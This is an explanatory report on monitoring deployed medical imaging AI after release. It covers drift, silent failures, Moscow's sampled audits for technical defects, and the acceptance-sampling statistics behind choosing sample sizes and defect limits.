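# Monitoring a deployed medical AI service by retrospective review and sampled defect audits

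## Why a diagnostic AI has to be checked after release

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for disease in medical images and laboratory samples. Most of these products are for radiology, which accounted for 777 of the 1,016 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2024, according to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025). Radiology products mark suspicious areas on mammograms, look for bleeding on head scans and sort chest X-rays so that the urgent ones come first. A developer usually tests such a product on a fixed set of cases, submits the results to a regulator and then sells it. The hospital that buys it may use it for years, while its patients and scanners change. A product that performs acceptably before release may therefore not do so later. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence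 in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviews the available ways to check for this.

Here, a *study* is one examination of one patient with all its images, and an *AI service* is the deployed software that receives studies and returns a result. A city-wide experiment in Moscow has put almost 14 million studies through 52 AI models since 2020 (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025, *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*). Nobody can recheck that many by hand, so a hospital has to decide which results to check and what to compare them with.

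### One chest X-ray, step by step

Suppose a family doctor sends a patient with a persistent cough for a chest X-ray. The image goes to the hospital's archive, where routing software uses the file's labels (type of scan, name of the image series) to determine whether to send a copy to the AI service. If the labels do not match the software's rule, the service never receives the image.

Many studies can be lost along this stretch. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) counted the losses for an AI at the University of Pennsylvania that looks for fatty liver on CT scans. Over 60 days, 3,178 studies looked eligible from their procedure codes, and 2,697 reached the AI server. The server rejected 1,706 because their image slices did not meet its technical criteria, as its designers intended. It analysed the other 991, but results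 for only 784 got back to the archive and the reporting system. Network faults caused the loss of the remaining 207, in batches. The analysis had finished on all 991, so testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed this problem. Problems with ordinary hospital equipment can also take the whole service down. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, which compared days with and without AI support, reports that failed hard drives, accidental server shutdowns and firewall problems made the AI unavailable on about 16 study days.

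If the X-ray does arrive, the AI turns it into a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the service flags the study as abnormal if the score is at or above a threshold. The score can be wrong because the tumour is hard to see, or because the software has analysed the wrong image. *Methodology for Conducting Post-Marketing Surveillance of Software as a Medical Device* (Zinchenko, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2022) shows a Moscow service that processed a side view of the chest although it could only handle frontal views. The threshold can also cause errors. Lowering it catches more disease but produces more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect.

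The service then returns a marked image, usually with some text. The Moscow group found faults in this output too when the service read chest X-rays: a mark outside the chest, contrast so altered that the result was unreadable, and a missing warning that the output came from software and needed a specialist's confirmation.

The radiologist acts last, and may accept the AI's result, overrule it or never look at it. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, followed 93,326 chest X-rays in five hospital trusts of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people. For 53 of them, the AI had marked the X-ray abnormal but the radiologist had judged it normal. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days where both had found the X-ray abnormal. One of the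 trial team attributes such delays to human readers overruling the AI, in University Hospitals Birmingham's statement on the trial, *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. That may be too strong, because the trial counted an X-ray as AI-abnormal for any finding, and some findings may have had nothing to do with the tumour. But a correct flag doesn't help the patient if the radiologist dismisses it, and testing the software alone would not reveal such dismissals.

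### A thousand patients

The basic measures are easiest to see on a small table. The figures come from Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, who ran a chest X-ray AI in seven Greater Manchester trusts in "shadow mode", with its results hidden from staff. Scaled to 1,000 patients and rounded, the most selective of their three settings gives this:

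| | AI flags the X-ray | AI does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No lung cancer | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of studies in which the disease is present, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients the AI flags as abnormal, here 9 of 10, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 891 of 990, also 90%. The *flag rate* is the share of all studies it flags, here 108 in 1,000, or 10.8%. The one missed cancer is a false negative, and the 99 false alarms are false positives.

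Any hospital can work out the flag rate by counting. The other three measures require knowing which patients have cancer. The source of that knowledge is called the *reference standard*, and it can be an expert's reading, the clinical report, pathology or the patient's later course. The Manchester figures depend heavily on this standard. Bramley and colleagues measured sensitivity on 1,282 patients from a cancer registry whose original X-ray report had described an abnormality. This excluded cancers that the radiologist had overlooked, so the 90% sensitivity doesn't measure how well the AI detects those. For the 13,802 routine X-rays, they had no individual diagnoses and assumed a prevalence of 1%, so the one missed patient in the table was calculated rather than observed.

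Low prevalence also makes an AI look better than it is. Of the 892 patients it did not flag, 891 (99.9%) were healthy, but software that flagged nobody would still be right about 99% of patients. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, gives a real example from an emergency department where 4 of 346 chest X-rays showed pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The AI missed one of the four cases, yet 99.7% of its negative results were right.

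Raising the AI's sensitivity makes it flag more patients. At the most inclusive of the three Manchester settings, it catches 97% of the cancers but flags 379 patients in 1,000 instead of 108. The trade-off is even harsher for software meant to report normal X-rays with no human reader. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with sensitivity above 99% but specificity between 28% and 67%.

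If the AI in the table began missing five of the ten cancers instead of one, while its false alarms stayed the same, it would flag 104 patients instead of 108. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

### Drift and silent failure

*Drift* is a change over time in patients, equipment, clinical practice or software that can alter how well the AI performs. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give two examples of drift in patients: a hospital uses a model trained on elderly people for a younger population, or an outbreak suddenly makes a rare disease common. Their example of drift in clinical practice is a revised guideline that changes the correct label for the same findings, so an unchanged AI starts giving outdated answers.

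New equipment can make an algorithm fail, as happened at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new type of CT scanner produced larger images with thinner slices, and an algorithm that outlines the arteries of the head and neck often crashed on them. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. Software upgrades to existing machines can be just as disruptive, as one mammography site found.

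An update can suddenly change a diagnostic AI's output. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a hospital that compared two versions of a tool that finds and measures lung nodules, small growths that may be early cancers. On the same scans, the versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size differed enough to change the follow-up.

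It is less clear how fast an AI's performance declines without a sudden change of this kind. Guan and colleagues cite a study of models that predict deaths in hospital, which stayed useful for more than a year after training and declined gradually. They also cite work on kidney-injury models over nine years, in which the models kept ranking patients correctly by risk but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed rates. With a fixed threshold, that drift is enough to change which patients are flagged. These models used patient records, though, and image-based models may decline at a different pace.

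A *silent failure* produces no error message or complaint, so nobody is prompted to look for it. At the Mayo Clinic, somebody changed the description of an MRI series, and the routing rule stopped recognising it. As a result, an algorithm that traces nerve fibres received no input, and its weekly runs fell to zero even though it had not crashed. The team found out from a weekly email of run counts. Slow drift can also be silent, because each day's output looks much like the previous day's.

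### Evaluation, auditing and monitoring

The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR), the UK professional body for radiologists and cancer specialists, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. *Evaluation* takes place before or at deployment and confirms that the AI performs as expected. *Auditing* is a structured, periodic review of outputs against a reference standard. *Monitoring* is the continuous or routine observation of performance and safety indicators to detect change. For the chest X-ray service, evaluation might be a month in shadow mode, an audit might be an expert's quarterly review of 200 past studies, and monitoring might be a daily count of flags.

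These terms overlap in practice. The College uses "post-deployment monitoring" for all checks after release, including audits, and suggests watching the flag rate and turnaround times between full audits. This report is mainly about the *retrospective audit*, a structured review, against stated criteria, of studies the AI has already processed. The term is slightly wider than the College's "auditing" because the criteria need not include a diagnosis.

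The College lists three things to monitor: people, process and product. *People* means whether staff use the AI as its makers intended. In a hypothetical case in the guidance, a radiographer sees an abnormality on a child's head CT but does not raise it, assuming the AI will move the scan up the queue. The AI was not designed for children, and the report comes hours late. *Process* means whether the AI handles all the relevant images and delivers its results promptly. The Pennsylvania system's loss of 207 results was a process failure. *Product* means whether the algorithm finds disease accurately. Tests before release concentrate on the product, but several of the failures along the X-ray's path involved people or process. Manufacturers also have legal duties after sale, but they are poorly placed to notice a renamed image series inside one hospital.

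### Technical defects and diagnostic errors

A *technical defect* is a fault in the output that a reviewer can see without making a diagnosis, such as a missing result, analysis of the wrong view, or a mark outside the organ. A *diagnostic error* is a missed disease or a report of disease where there is none. To recognise a diagnostic error, someone has to know or judge what the patient has.

The Moscow groups check for technical defects separately from accuracy. Zinchenko and colleagues look for defects in routine weekly or monthly samples, and measure accuracy on a larger set of studies with confirmed diagnoses. Vasilev and colleagues counted missing and incomplete outputs each month, while an expert radiologist scored the clinical content of a much smaller sample.

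Institutions differ in how they separate technical defects from diagnostic errors. The Mayo Clinic calls a region marked in the wrong spot an "algorithmic failure" and uses "technical failure" to mean that the software produced no output. In Moscow, a mark outside the target organ is a technical defect. A mark on a harmless shadow inside the lung is a diagnostic error under any definition, since only someone who has interpreted the image can say that the shadow is harmless.

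Diagnostic errors and technical defects can occur independently. For the missed cancer in the table, the service returned an image on time, with its warning label and normal contrast. A reviewer working from a list of technical defects would approve it, as they would the images of the 891 healthy patients. Conversely, an output that lacks the software's version number may still carry a correct diagnosis. A hospital could therefore remove every technical defect and still miss as many cancers as before.

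### Three ways to check

*Sampled inspection* is adapted from factory quality control. The hospital treats all the studies from one reporting period, such as a month, as a batch. It draws a sample, has experts check it for a fixed list of technical defects, and acts if the share of defective studies exceeds a limit. The method requires few studies and no confirmed diagnoses.

Others would *compare every AI result with the clinical report*. In the RCR's example protocol for pneumothorax, software searches the reports for the condition and compares them with the AI's findings, and radiologists examine the mismatches. A manual version of this comparison was the most common method among the 16 radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed. The comparison checks directly for diagnostic errors, but it uses the report as a substitute for the true diagnosis.

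*Continuous monitoring without a reference diagnosis* does not use that stand-in. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, propose tracking whether the AI's inputs and outputs stay stable and how far its predictions move from a baseline taken at deployment, and sending an alert when they move too far. Andersen and colleagues caution that the link between such signals and actual performance is highly unpredictable.

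Disagreement about how to monitor is sharpest over rare misses. At one missed cancer per 1,000 patients, a random sample of 100 studies will contain none about nine times in ten. Neither the AI's result nor the radiologist's report can simply be taken as the correct diagnosis. In the NHS trial the two disagreed on 30.3% of X-rays, and expert review found something that needed action in 6,750 of those 28,261 cases. The approaches also differ in speed, since a monthly sample may come weeks after a fault that an automatic alert could catch within days. A study that never reached the AI has no result to sample or compare, so the gap can be found only by counting the studies that should have arrived. All of these checks need staff, and departments are often already short of radiologists.

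## The case for sampled inspection against a list of defects

Supporters of sampled inspection start from the shortage of experts to check AI results. *A methodology for selection and quality control of the radiological computer vision* (Andreychenko, Logunova et al., 2022) reports that 18 AI models analysed 1,468,872 studies in 2020, the first year of Moscow's city-wide programme. An expert who spent one minute on each result would need about 24,500 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. Checking 80 studies per model each month at the same pace would take about 290 hours a year. The Moscow Department of Health saw AI partly as a remedy for a staff shortage, and checking every result would defeat that purpose by taking up the same staff's time.

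Some faults only become apparent when somebody opens the image, although having a computer count results would be far cheaper. Andreychenko and colleagues show a chest CT on which the AI marked the contents of the bowel as disease. On another, an AI looking for signs of COVID-19 marked fluid around the lung, a real abnormality but not the one it was meant to find. Both times the service had returned a marked image, so a count of completed studies would have included it as a success. The Moscow team says engineers may not notice such faults either, and therefore wants radiologists involved at every stage.

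Supporters also want a rule that the hospital and the developer can both apply. Two radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow, and the developer can dispute either opinion, but it is much harder to argue about whether a mark lies outside the chest. When Vasilev and colleagues tested the mammography service Celsus, they set a pass mark for technical defects but none for an expert's scores of its clinical content, because they considered a radiologist's view subjective. Developers also have money at stake. In the programme's early period, the state paid them for each study analysed, starting after three months of live use, so a developer whose service was disconnected would lose that income.

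### Before the first inspection

In Moscow, a service has to pass several tests before anyone samples its routine output. *Methodology for testing and monitoring artificial intelligence-based software for medical diagnostics* (Vasiliev, Vlazimirsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeating cycle of self-testing, functional testing, calibration testing, technological monitoring (the inspection for defects), clinical monitoring, feedback and refinement.

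Andreychenko and colleagues describe three earlier tests. In the first, self-testing, developers try their software on sample files from the city's scanners. Radiologists and engineers then use five studies to check that the service produces everything it should. In the calibration test, data scientists measure its accuracy on 100 studies, half of them with the disease. In 2020 this process eliminated 25 of 40 products. The list of defects can leave out diagnostic accuracy partly because the calibration test has already removed the least accurate software, although that test cannot rule out later drift.

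Whenever a device first sent images to a service, or to an updated version of one, the team also tested the service on two studies from that device. The test covered 295 devices, and 11% of the CT scanners, 29% of the X-ray machines and 32% of the mammography machines were incompatible with the AI. The team concluded that developers need sample files from every individual device, not just from each model.

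### How an inspection works

Zinchenko and colleagues describe an inspection carried out every week or every month. Inspectors divide the studies a service has processed into those it flagged and those it did not, then take a pseudo-random sample, three quarters of it from the flagged studies and one quarter from the rest. The programme later settled on a sample of 80, made up of 60 flagged studies and 20 unflagged ones. Medical experts open each sampled study with the AI's output and look for any defect on a fixed list. The service stays within the limit if no more than 10% of the sampled studies, or 8 out of 80, have a defect.

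The sample is weighted towards flagged studies because the AI must also mark the location of what it finds in them, and this extra step can go wrong. At the flag rate in the earlier Manchester example (10.8%), a random sample of 80 would contain only about nine flagged studies. Including 60 flagged studies instead gives the experts many more marks to inspect for the same effort.

The drawback is that the defect rate in the sample no longer represents the rate in the batch. Suppose a service flags 10% of its studies, and 16% of the flagged studies and 4% of the others have defects. The sample will show 13% on average, which is over the limit, although only 5.2% of the whole batch is defective. If defects are more common in unflagged studies, the sample makes the service look better than it is. Inspectors could correct for this by weighting the flagged and unflagged results by their shares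 of the batch, but Zinchenko and colleagues describe no such step.

They also don't derive the 10% limit from any estimate of harm to patients. The programme adopted the limit, which they note agrees with a clause in the Russian version of ISO 2859-1, an international standard for accepting or rejecting batches of goods based on a sample.

### The list of defects

Zinchenko and colleagues compiled their list from faults they had already found in several of the city's AI services. It has three groups, and each defect is either critical or non-critical. A defect is critical if it makes the intended use of the software "practically impossible or unacceptable".

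| Group | Defect | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted images | Cropping in the region of interest | Critical |
| | Change in brightness or contrast that the user cannot correct | Critical |
| | Mark outside the target organ | Critical |
| Errors in the result | No result | Critical |
| | Analysis of only some of the images, or of the wrong view or series | Critical |
| | No interpretation of the findings | Critical |
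| | Two contradictory interpretations from the same service | Critical |
| | Contradictory information within the interpretation of an image | Critical |
| | No warning that software processed the study and a specialist must confirm it | Critical |
| | No software name or version | Non-critical |
| | No original and processed images in the output, where the documentation promises them | Non-critical |
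| Excessive time | Processing takes longer than the doctor does | Critical |

A missing warning is treated as critical even when the image itself is fine. The stated reason is that patients might see the image without knowing that it came from software and that no doctor had confirmed it, and become confused or anxious. The time limit depends on how fast doctors work, so it differs between a chest X-ray and a CT scan with hundreds of images. In 2020 the programme used fixed times instead, allowing up to 10 minutes per study in the calibration test and later tracking how many studies took more than 6.5 minutes.

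The grades do not affect the 10% limit. The service exceeds the limit if nine studies in a sample of 80 lack only the software's version number, but not if eight have no result at all. A separate, stricter limit for critical defects would prevent this.

Because the list comes from past faults, it may have no entry for a new one. An expert who opens the image can still notice something strange, which is an advantage over an automatic count, but has nowhere to record it on a fixed list. The programme's requirements for functional testing include a catch-all entry for "other critical errors", and adding one here would also be sensible. Zinchenko and colleagues think their method could work in any field of medicine that uses clinical data, if each field draws up its own list. For example, an entry about the wrong X-ray view would be of little use to a laboratory that uses AI on tissue slides.

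### Faults a computer can count

Finding some of these defects does not require an expert, or even a sample. In 2020, Andreychenko and colleagues assigned slow processing and studies that the AI had failed to analyse or return to data scientists, and faults in the content of the results to radiologists. Engineers could also recognise obvious malfunctions, such as a distorted original image or an analysis of a phantom (a test object for checking the scanner) instead of the patient.

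For Celsus, Vasilev and colleagues counted two kinds of defect in every mammogram sent to the service each month. Group A was studies with no AI output. Group B was incomplete analyses: a standard mammogram has four images, two of each breast, and the AI had analysed only one, two or three of them. The defect level for each group is

defect level = D / S × 100%,

where D is the number of studies with that defect and S is the number submitted in the month. If the hospitals submit 20,000 mammograms and 600 come back incomplete, the level for group B is 3%. There is no sampling error, because the count covers the whole batch.

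The paper applies the 10% limit to each group separately, so a month with 9% missing results and 9% incomplete analyses would pass, although nearly a fifth of the studies had defects. Its summary of the pass criteria is stricter, with a single 10% limit for studies with technical defects of any kind.

In August 2026, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues reported on a second service, Third Opinion, in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*. They logged the same two kinds of defect automatically, because experts could not review more than 6,000 studies a month. An expert reviewed samples of 80 studies, again with the 75:25 mix, but only at the start and end of the monitoring and after each software update. They attribute this limited schedule to a shortage of experts.

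Automatic counting detects very few of the defects on the list. A service that analysed all four images but placed its mark outside the breast would have no defect in groups A or B. The low rates from these two mammography studies therefore cannot be compared with rates from samples that experts have examined.

### What happens above the limit

The team normally inspects the service once a month. According to Andreychenko and colleagues, if more than 10% of the studies have defects, the team inspects weekly until the rate drops below 10% again. It reports the defects to the developer, and if they persist, it disconnects the AI from the scanners.

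Exceeding the 10% limit leads directly to weekly checks, but disconnecting a service requires a decision. Andreychenko and colleagues do not specify how many bad weeks should lead to disconnection, so a developer cannot predict when it will happen. Celsus exceeded the limit more than once, and Vasilev and colleagues report that they responded mildly, advising the developer to look for the cause and update the software.

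The Moscow Health Department sets the programme's conditions by order. Order No. 51 of January 2021 covered that year, and order No. 160 of November 2022 covered 2022. In *Technological defects in software based on artificial intelligence*, Zinchenko and Arzamasov use the groups of defects in these orders to classify what they found. The health authority therefore decides what counts as a defect, and no single developer can change the definition.

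The Celsus study gives the clearest account of what the testers and the developer each had to do. The testers sent the developer a report every month. The developer told the testers about each new version and documented the changes. If an update altered the design or main functions of the AI, the testers repeated the calibration test on 100 studies. If it only corrected coding errors, they kept monitoring to see whether the defects declined.

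Radiologists can also report a fault between inspections. In Andreychenko and colleagues' account, a form in the image viewer lets them agree or disagree with the AI. If they disagree, they have to choose a reason, and one option is a technological defect. The monitoring team then confirms the defect in the usual way.

This is far more frequent than the law requires. The Eurasian Economic Union, to which Russia belongs, puts software of this kind in the highest risk class and requires its maker to carry out surveillance once a year for three years after registration. Moscow also uses the limit to decide which services may earn money from routine care. Third Opinion had to keep its defect rate under 10%, and meet conditions on accuracy and clinical quality, before it could be used under the city's compulsory health insurance. Vasilev and colleagues describe these thresholds as criteria for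 their own health system and do not recommend them as an international standard.

### Results of the inspections

By 2022 the programme had carried out more than 550 tests, 60% of them on CT services, 28% on X-ray and 12% on mammography. Between September and November 2021, Zinchenko and colleagues found defects at an average rate of 13%, with a standard deviation of 4.2%. This average exceeded the programme's limit more than a year after the programme began.

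The two most common defects, both critical, were a missing interpretation of the findings (28% of defects) and a mark outside the target organ (26%). The automatic mammography counts would have missed both, since the service had returned a result and could have analysed every image. This is good evidence for having a person check the output, at least at this stage of the programme.

Zinchenko and colleagues write in the abstract that the number of flaws "decreased to 5%" in later tests, but in the main text they report "a 5% reduction in flaws". If the rate started at 13%, a fall to 5% would put the services well within the limit. A fall of five percentage points would leave 8%, and a relative reduction of 5% would leave more than 12%, which is still above the limit. The paper has no table of results over time to show which reading is right.

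Zinchenko and Arzamasov looked directly at trends in defects, using 14 samples of 20 studies from two mammography services in 2021 and 12 samples of 80 studies from a service that looks for bleeding on head CTs in 2022 and 2023. The number of defects declined in both cases. However, the mammography samples total only 280 studies, and one more defective study in a sample of 20 raises the defect rate by five percentage points.

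The Celsus figures cover about 600,000 mammograms from 112 medical facilities between March 2021 and December 2022. Over that period, the average defect rate fell from 9.0% to 1.0%. A lighter load cannot explain the improvement, because the number of studies rose from about 18,000 a month in 2021 to 35,000 a month in 2022. Most of the defects were incomplete analyses.

The decline was uneven, with defects most frequent in the first five months and rising again in months 12 and 19 (February and September 2022). Vasilev and colleagues list the main causes of defects over the whole period as badly configured mammography machines, wrong settings chosen by technicians, faults in the image archive and errors by the AI's developer. They do not give a separate cause for each rise.

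Third Opinion started from a better position. Its average defect rate fell from 3.0% to 0.8%, and it exceeded the limit in only one of 25 months, when 11.1% of the analyses were incomplete. The authors describe this as a decrease of 26.7%, but a fall from 3.0% to 0.8% is a decrease of about 73%. (The final rate is 26.7% of the initial one, which is probably where the number comes from.)

### Did the inspections cause the improvement?

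In Moscow, Zinchenko and colleagues credit their method with gradually reducing defects through timely improvements to the algorithms. Zinchenko and Arzamasov are more cautious, writing that the downward trend in defects "may indicate" that the software improved because of the monitoring.

The main difficulty is that none of these studies had a comparison group. Every service studied was inspected, so nobody knows how quickly the defects would have declined without inspection. New software often has early faults that its developer would fix anyway. Third Opinion received six updates during its monitoring, and Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of particular updates from those of simultaneous changes in the data and in how hospitals worked.

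The timing of the Celsus updates weakens the inference further. The worst period ended after month 5, but the first new version of the model during monitoring came in month 9. It added a new type of finding and a standard scale for the suspicion of cancer, because radiologists had asked for such features. The next version, in month 15, added more types of finding and a check on image quality. Vasilev and colleagues do not present either update as a response to the defect reports. Smaller corrections to the code may have come earlier, but three of the four causes that Vasilev and colleagues list lie outside the AI, and it is just as possible that hospitals reconfigured their machines or that technicians learned the right settings.

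Updates can also introduce faults. Andreychenko and colleagues warn that defects may suddenly increase after a software change, and Zinchenko and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration as attributing 79% of the software errors found after registration to such changes. The two later rises in Celsus's defects came three and four months after its updates. That gap is too long to blame the updates with confidence, but the rises don't fit the idea that each new version made the service more reliable.

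If the programme disconnects the service with the most defects, the average number of defects per service falls even if none of the remaining services has improved. Disconnection benefits patients, but the lower average is not evidence that developers improved their products in response to inspection.

The people reporting the success also had an interest in it. Staff of the centre that runs the programme co-wrote the Moscow papers. Two of the nine people who wrote the Celsus study worked for the company that makes Celsus. Four of the twelve who wrote the later study worked for Third Opinion's developer, although those four declare that they took no part in the data analysis. Celsus's developer told the testers that outside testing had motivated it to improve the software. This testimony has some value, but the company benefited from the programme, and the city's health insurance began paying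 for the use of its product in January 2023.

In one clear case, however, checking led to a repair. Before Celsus went into use, a radiologist noticed that its output lacked the label "For research purposes only" and marked findings in colour, which is hard to see on the monochrome monitors used for mammography. The testers reported both faults, the developer corrected them, and a second test confirmed the corrections. This happened in functional testing, but a defect found in a monthly sample can reach the developer by the same route. It is therefore reasonable to believe that inspections get particular faults fixed, although it is unknown how much of the fall from 9.0% to 1.0% they account for.

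A better test would be fairly easy to run. The programme could automatically log missing and incomplete results for all new services from the first day, but start sending reports to some developers several months later than to others. If defects declined faster among the developers who received reports early, the difference could be attributed to the reports.

### The programme in 2026

Moscow has continued to expand the programme without such a test. HealthManagement (2026) reports that more than 60 AI services in the city have processed nearly 18 million studies since 2020. The centre that runs the programme now publishes a "maturity matrix", which rates each service by technical defect rate and diagnostic accuracy so that hospitals can choose between services. A national platform, MosMedAI, gives more than 2,000 health facilities in 74 Russian regions access to 17 of the services. A defect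 rate from Moscow can therefore influence which service a hospital elsewhere uses, even though several causes of defects, such as machine settings and archive faults, are local.

The 75:25 sample has different consequences for one of the newer uses of AI. Since May 2024, AI in Moscow has sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal with no radiologist involved at that step. A radiologist reports the abnormal ones within 24 hours, while the AI's report on the normal ones goes straight into the patient's record. If the inspectors kept the 75:25 mix for such a service, they would draw 60 of every 80 studies from the group that a radiologist reads anyway, and only 20 from the group that no radiologist sees.

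## How many studies to review, and what a passed sample proves

Moscow's inspectors review 80 studies and allow up to 8 with a defect. How strict this is depends on how often a bad month would pass, which can be calculated using the statistics of *acceptance sampling*. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, traces the method to tables that Dodge and Romig compiled at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s. The US military developed its own version during the Second World War because it could not inspect every munition.

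### From a sample to a decision

The inspector draws a random sample from a batch, such as one month's studies, and counts the studies with a defect. If the count is no higher than the *acceptance number*, the batch passes.

Chance can mislead the inspector in two ways. A good batch may fail because the sample includes unusually many of its few defects. The probability of this is the *supplier's risk*, since the developer bears the consequences. A bad batch may also pass because the sample includes very few of its many defects. The probability of this is the *consumer's risk*, which falls on the hospital and its patients. Both risks can be calculated only after someone decides which defect rates count as good and bad. The customary limits are 5% for the supplier's risk and 10% for the consumer's.

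Both risks come from the binomial formula for the probability that a batch passes:

P(pass) = Σ (from m = 0 to c) of [n! / (m! (n − m)!)] × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m)

Here n is the sample size, c is the acceptance number, p is the share of defective studies in the batch, and m is the number of defective studies in the sample. The part in square brackets is the number of ways that m of the n sampled studies can be defective.

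Suppose the inspector draws 80 studies, allows 2 defects, and 1% of the batch is defective. The sample will contain no defects 44.8% of the time, one 36.2% and two 14.4%. The batch therefore passes about 95% of the time, and the supplier's risk is about 5%.

The formula assumes that drawing one study does not change the odds for the next. This is accurate enough if the sample is less than about a tenth of the batch. The size of a large batch therefore hardly matters, so a sample of 80 studies provides nearly as much information about a batch of 100,000 as about a batch of 1,000. For small batches, statisticians use the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the studies already drawn.

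### Why Moscow reviews 80 studies

The choice of 80 comes from *Approaches to Sampling for Quality Control of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research* (2023). Chetverikov, Arzamasov and colleagues, most of whom worked at the centre that runs the Moscow programme, compared four ways of choosing a sample for manual review from batches of 1,000 to 100,000 studies.

The simplest method asks how many studies are needed to estimate the defect rate with a given precision:

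n = N t² w q / (N Δ² + t² w q)

N is the size of the batch, w the expected share of studies without defects (0.9), q the share with defects (0.1), and Δ the largest tolerable error (0.05). The constant t is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The required sample is 138 studies for a large batch, or about 122 for a batch of 1,000. A hospital that reviewed this many would usually know its defect rate to within five percentage points, but it would still need a rule for passing or failing the batch.

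Next, they fixed the acceptance number at 2 and calculated both risks for four sample sizes. They counted a batch with 1% defects as good and one with 10% as bad.

| Sample size | Good batch fails (supplier's risk) | Bad batch passes (consumer's risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 41% |
| 50 | 1% | 11% |
| 80 | 5% | 1% |
| 138 | 16% | 0% |

Of the sample sizes compared, only 80 keeps the supplier's risk within 5% and the consumer's risk within 10%. By the binomial formula, however, 52 studies would also meet both limits, with risks of 1.5% and 9.7%. The sample of 138 looks unfair to developers only because the acceptance number stayed at 2 while the sample grew. If 4 defects were allowed, the supplier's risk would be about 1% and the consumer's about 0.1%. A sample of 80 is still a sensible compromise between protection and labour.

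A third method, based on the power of a statistical test, favoured 80 or 120 studies. It gives a supplier's risk of 32.3% for 80 studies with 2 defects allowed, which seems to contradict the table above. That figure matches the chance of failing a batch with 2.5% defects (2 in 80) instead of 1%, so the two methods used different definitions of a good batch. The third method also reports no supplier's risk for plans that allow no defects, which is true only if the batch has no defects. If 1% of the studies were defective, a sample of 80 with none allowed would fail the batch 55% of the time.

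For the fourth method, Chetverikov and colleagues used the tables in ISO 2859-1, the standard that the Moscow team also cites to support its 10% limit. These tables are arranged by batch size and by *acceptance quality limit*, the worst average defect rate that the buyer considers satisfactory. For a limit of 10%, the paper reports a sample of 125 with no defects allowed or, for batches above 10,000, a sample of 500 with one defect allowed.

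Those plans can't be meant for a limit of 10%, because a batch with 10% defects would almost never pass. The paper gives their supplier's risks as 11.8% and 9.02%, which are correct for a defect rate of 0.1%. (For the smaller sample, 1 − 0.999^125 is 11.8%.) The standard has separate columns for 0.10% and 10%, so Chetverikov and colleagues may have read the wrong one. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the American forerunner of the ISO standard, supports this explanation. Its minimum sample for a limit of 0.10% is 125, while its 10% column allows up to 21 defects in a sample of that size.

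The apparent mistake makes the ISO method look far more demanding than it is. It doesn't undermine the choice of 80, which comes from the binomial calculation.

### Two defects or eight

The calculation that justified 80 studies allowed 2 defects, whereas Moscow's inspection rule allows 8. The same 80 studies give very different protection under these two rules:

| Defective share of the batch | Passes with up to 2 defects | Passes with up to 8 defects |
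|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99% |
| 3% | 57% | over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 98% |
| 10% | 1% | 59% |
| 15% | under 1% | 13% |
| 20% | under 1% | 1% |

The programme therefore cannot cite the 1% consumer's risk to support its 10% rule. That rule would pass a batch with 10% defects 59% of the time. If the health authority wanted to pass such a batch at most 10% of the time, it could keep the sample of 80 and allow at most 4 defects, lowering the risk to about 9%.

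A single 10% limit also leaves unclear whether a batch with exactly 10% defects is good or bad. *Developing Sampling Plans for the Verification of the Effectiveness of Technical Measures* (Cormier, Mallet and Goguen, 2026) avoids this problem by setting two limits before choosing a sample. In its example, which concerns muddy water from construction sites, a 10% failure rate is acceptable and a 20% rate is not. The risk of failing an acceptable site must be at most 5%, and the risk of passing an unacceptable one at most 10%. A sample of 25 measurements with 5 failures allowed would pass a site with a 20% failure rate 62% of the time. With 110 measurements and 16 failures allowed, that risk falls to 9%. A hospital could likewise begin designing its audit by setting the defect rate it will accept and the rate it must detect.

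What a hospital can conclude from a pass depends on the number of defects found. If it finds none in a random sample of 80, it can be 95% confident that the defect rate of the batch is below about 4%. With 2 defects the upper limit is about 8%, and with 8 it is about 17%. A report that gives the number of defects is therefore much more informative than one that says only "passed".

The consumer's risk, the chance that a bad batch passes, is also easy to mistake for the chance that a passed batch is bad. Suppose 80 of every 100 batches have 1% defects and the other 20 have 10%. If inspectors allow up to 8 defects in a sample, all the good batches and about 12 of the bad ones pass, so 13% of the passed batches are bad. If they allow only 2, almost none of the passed batches are bad.

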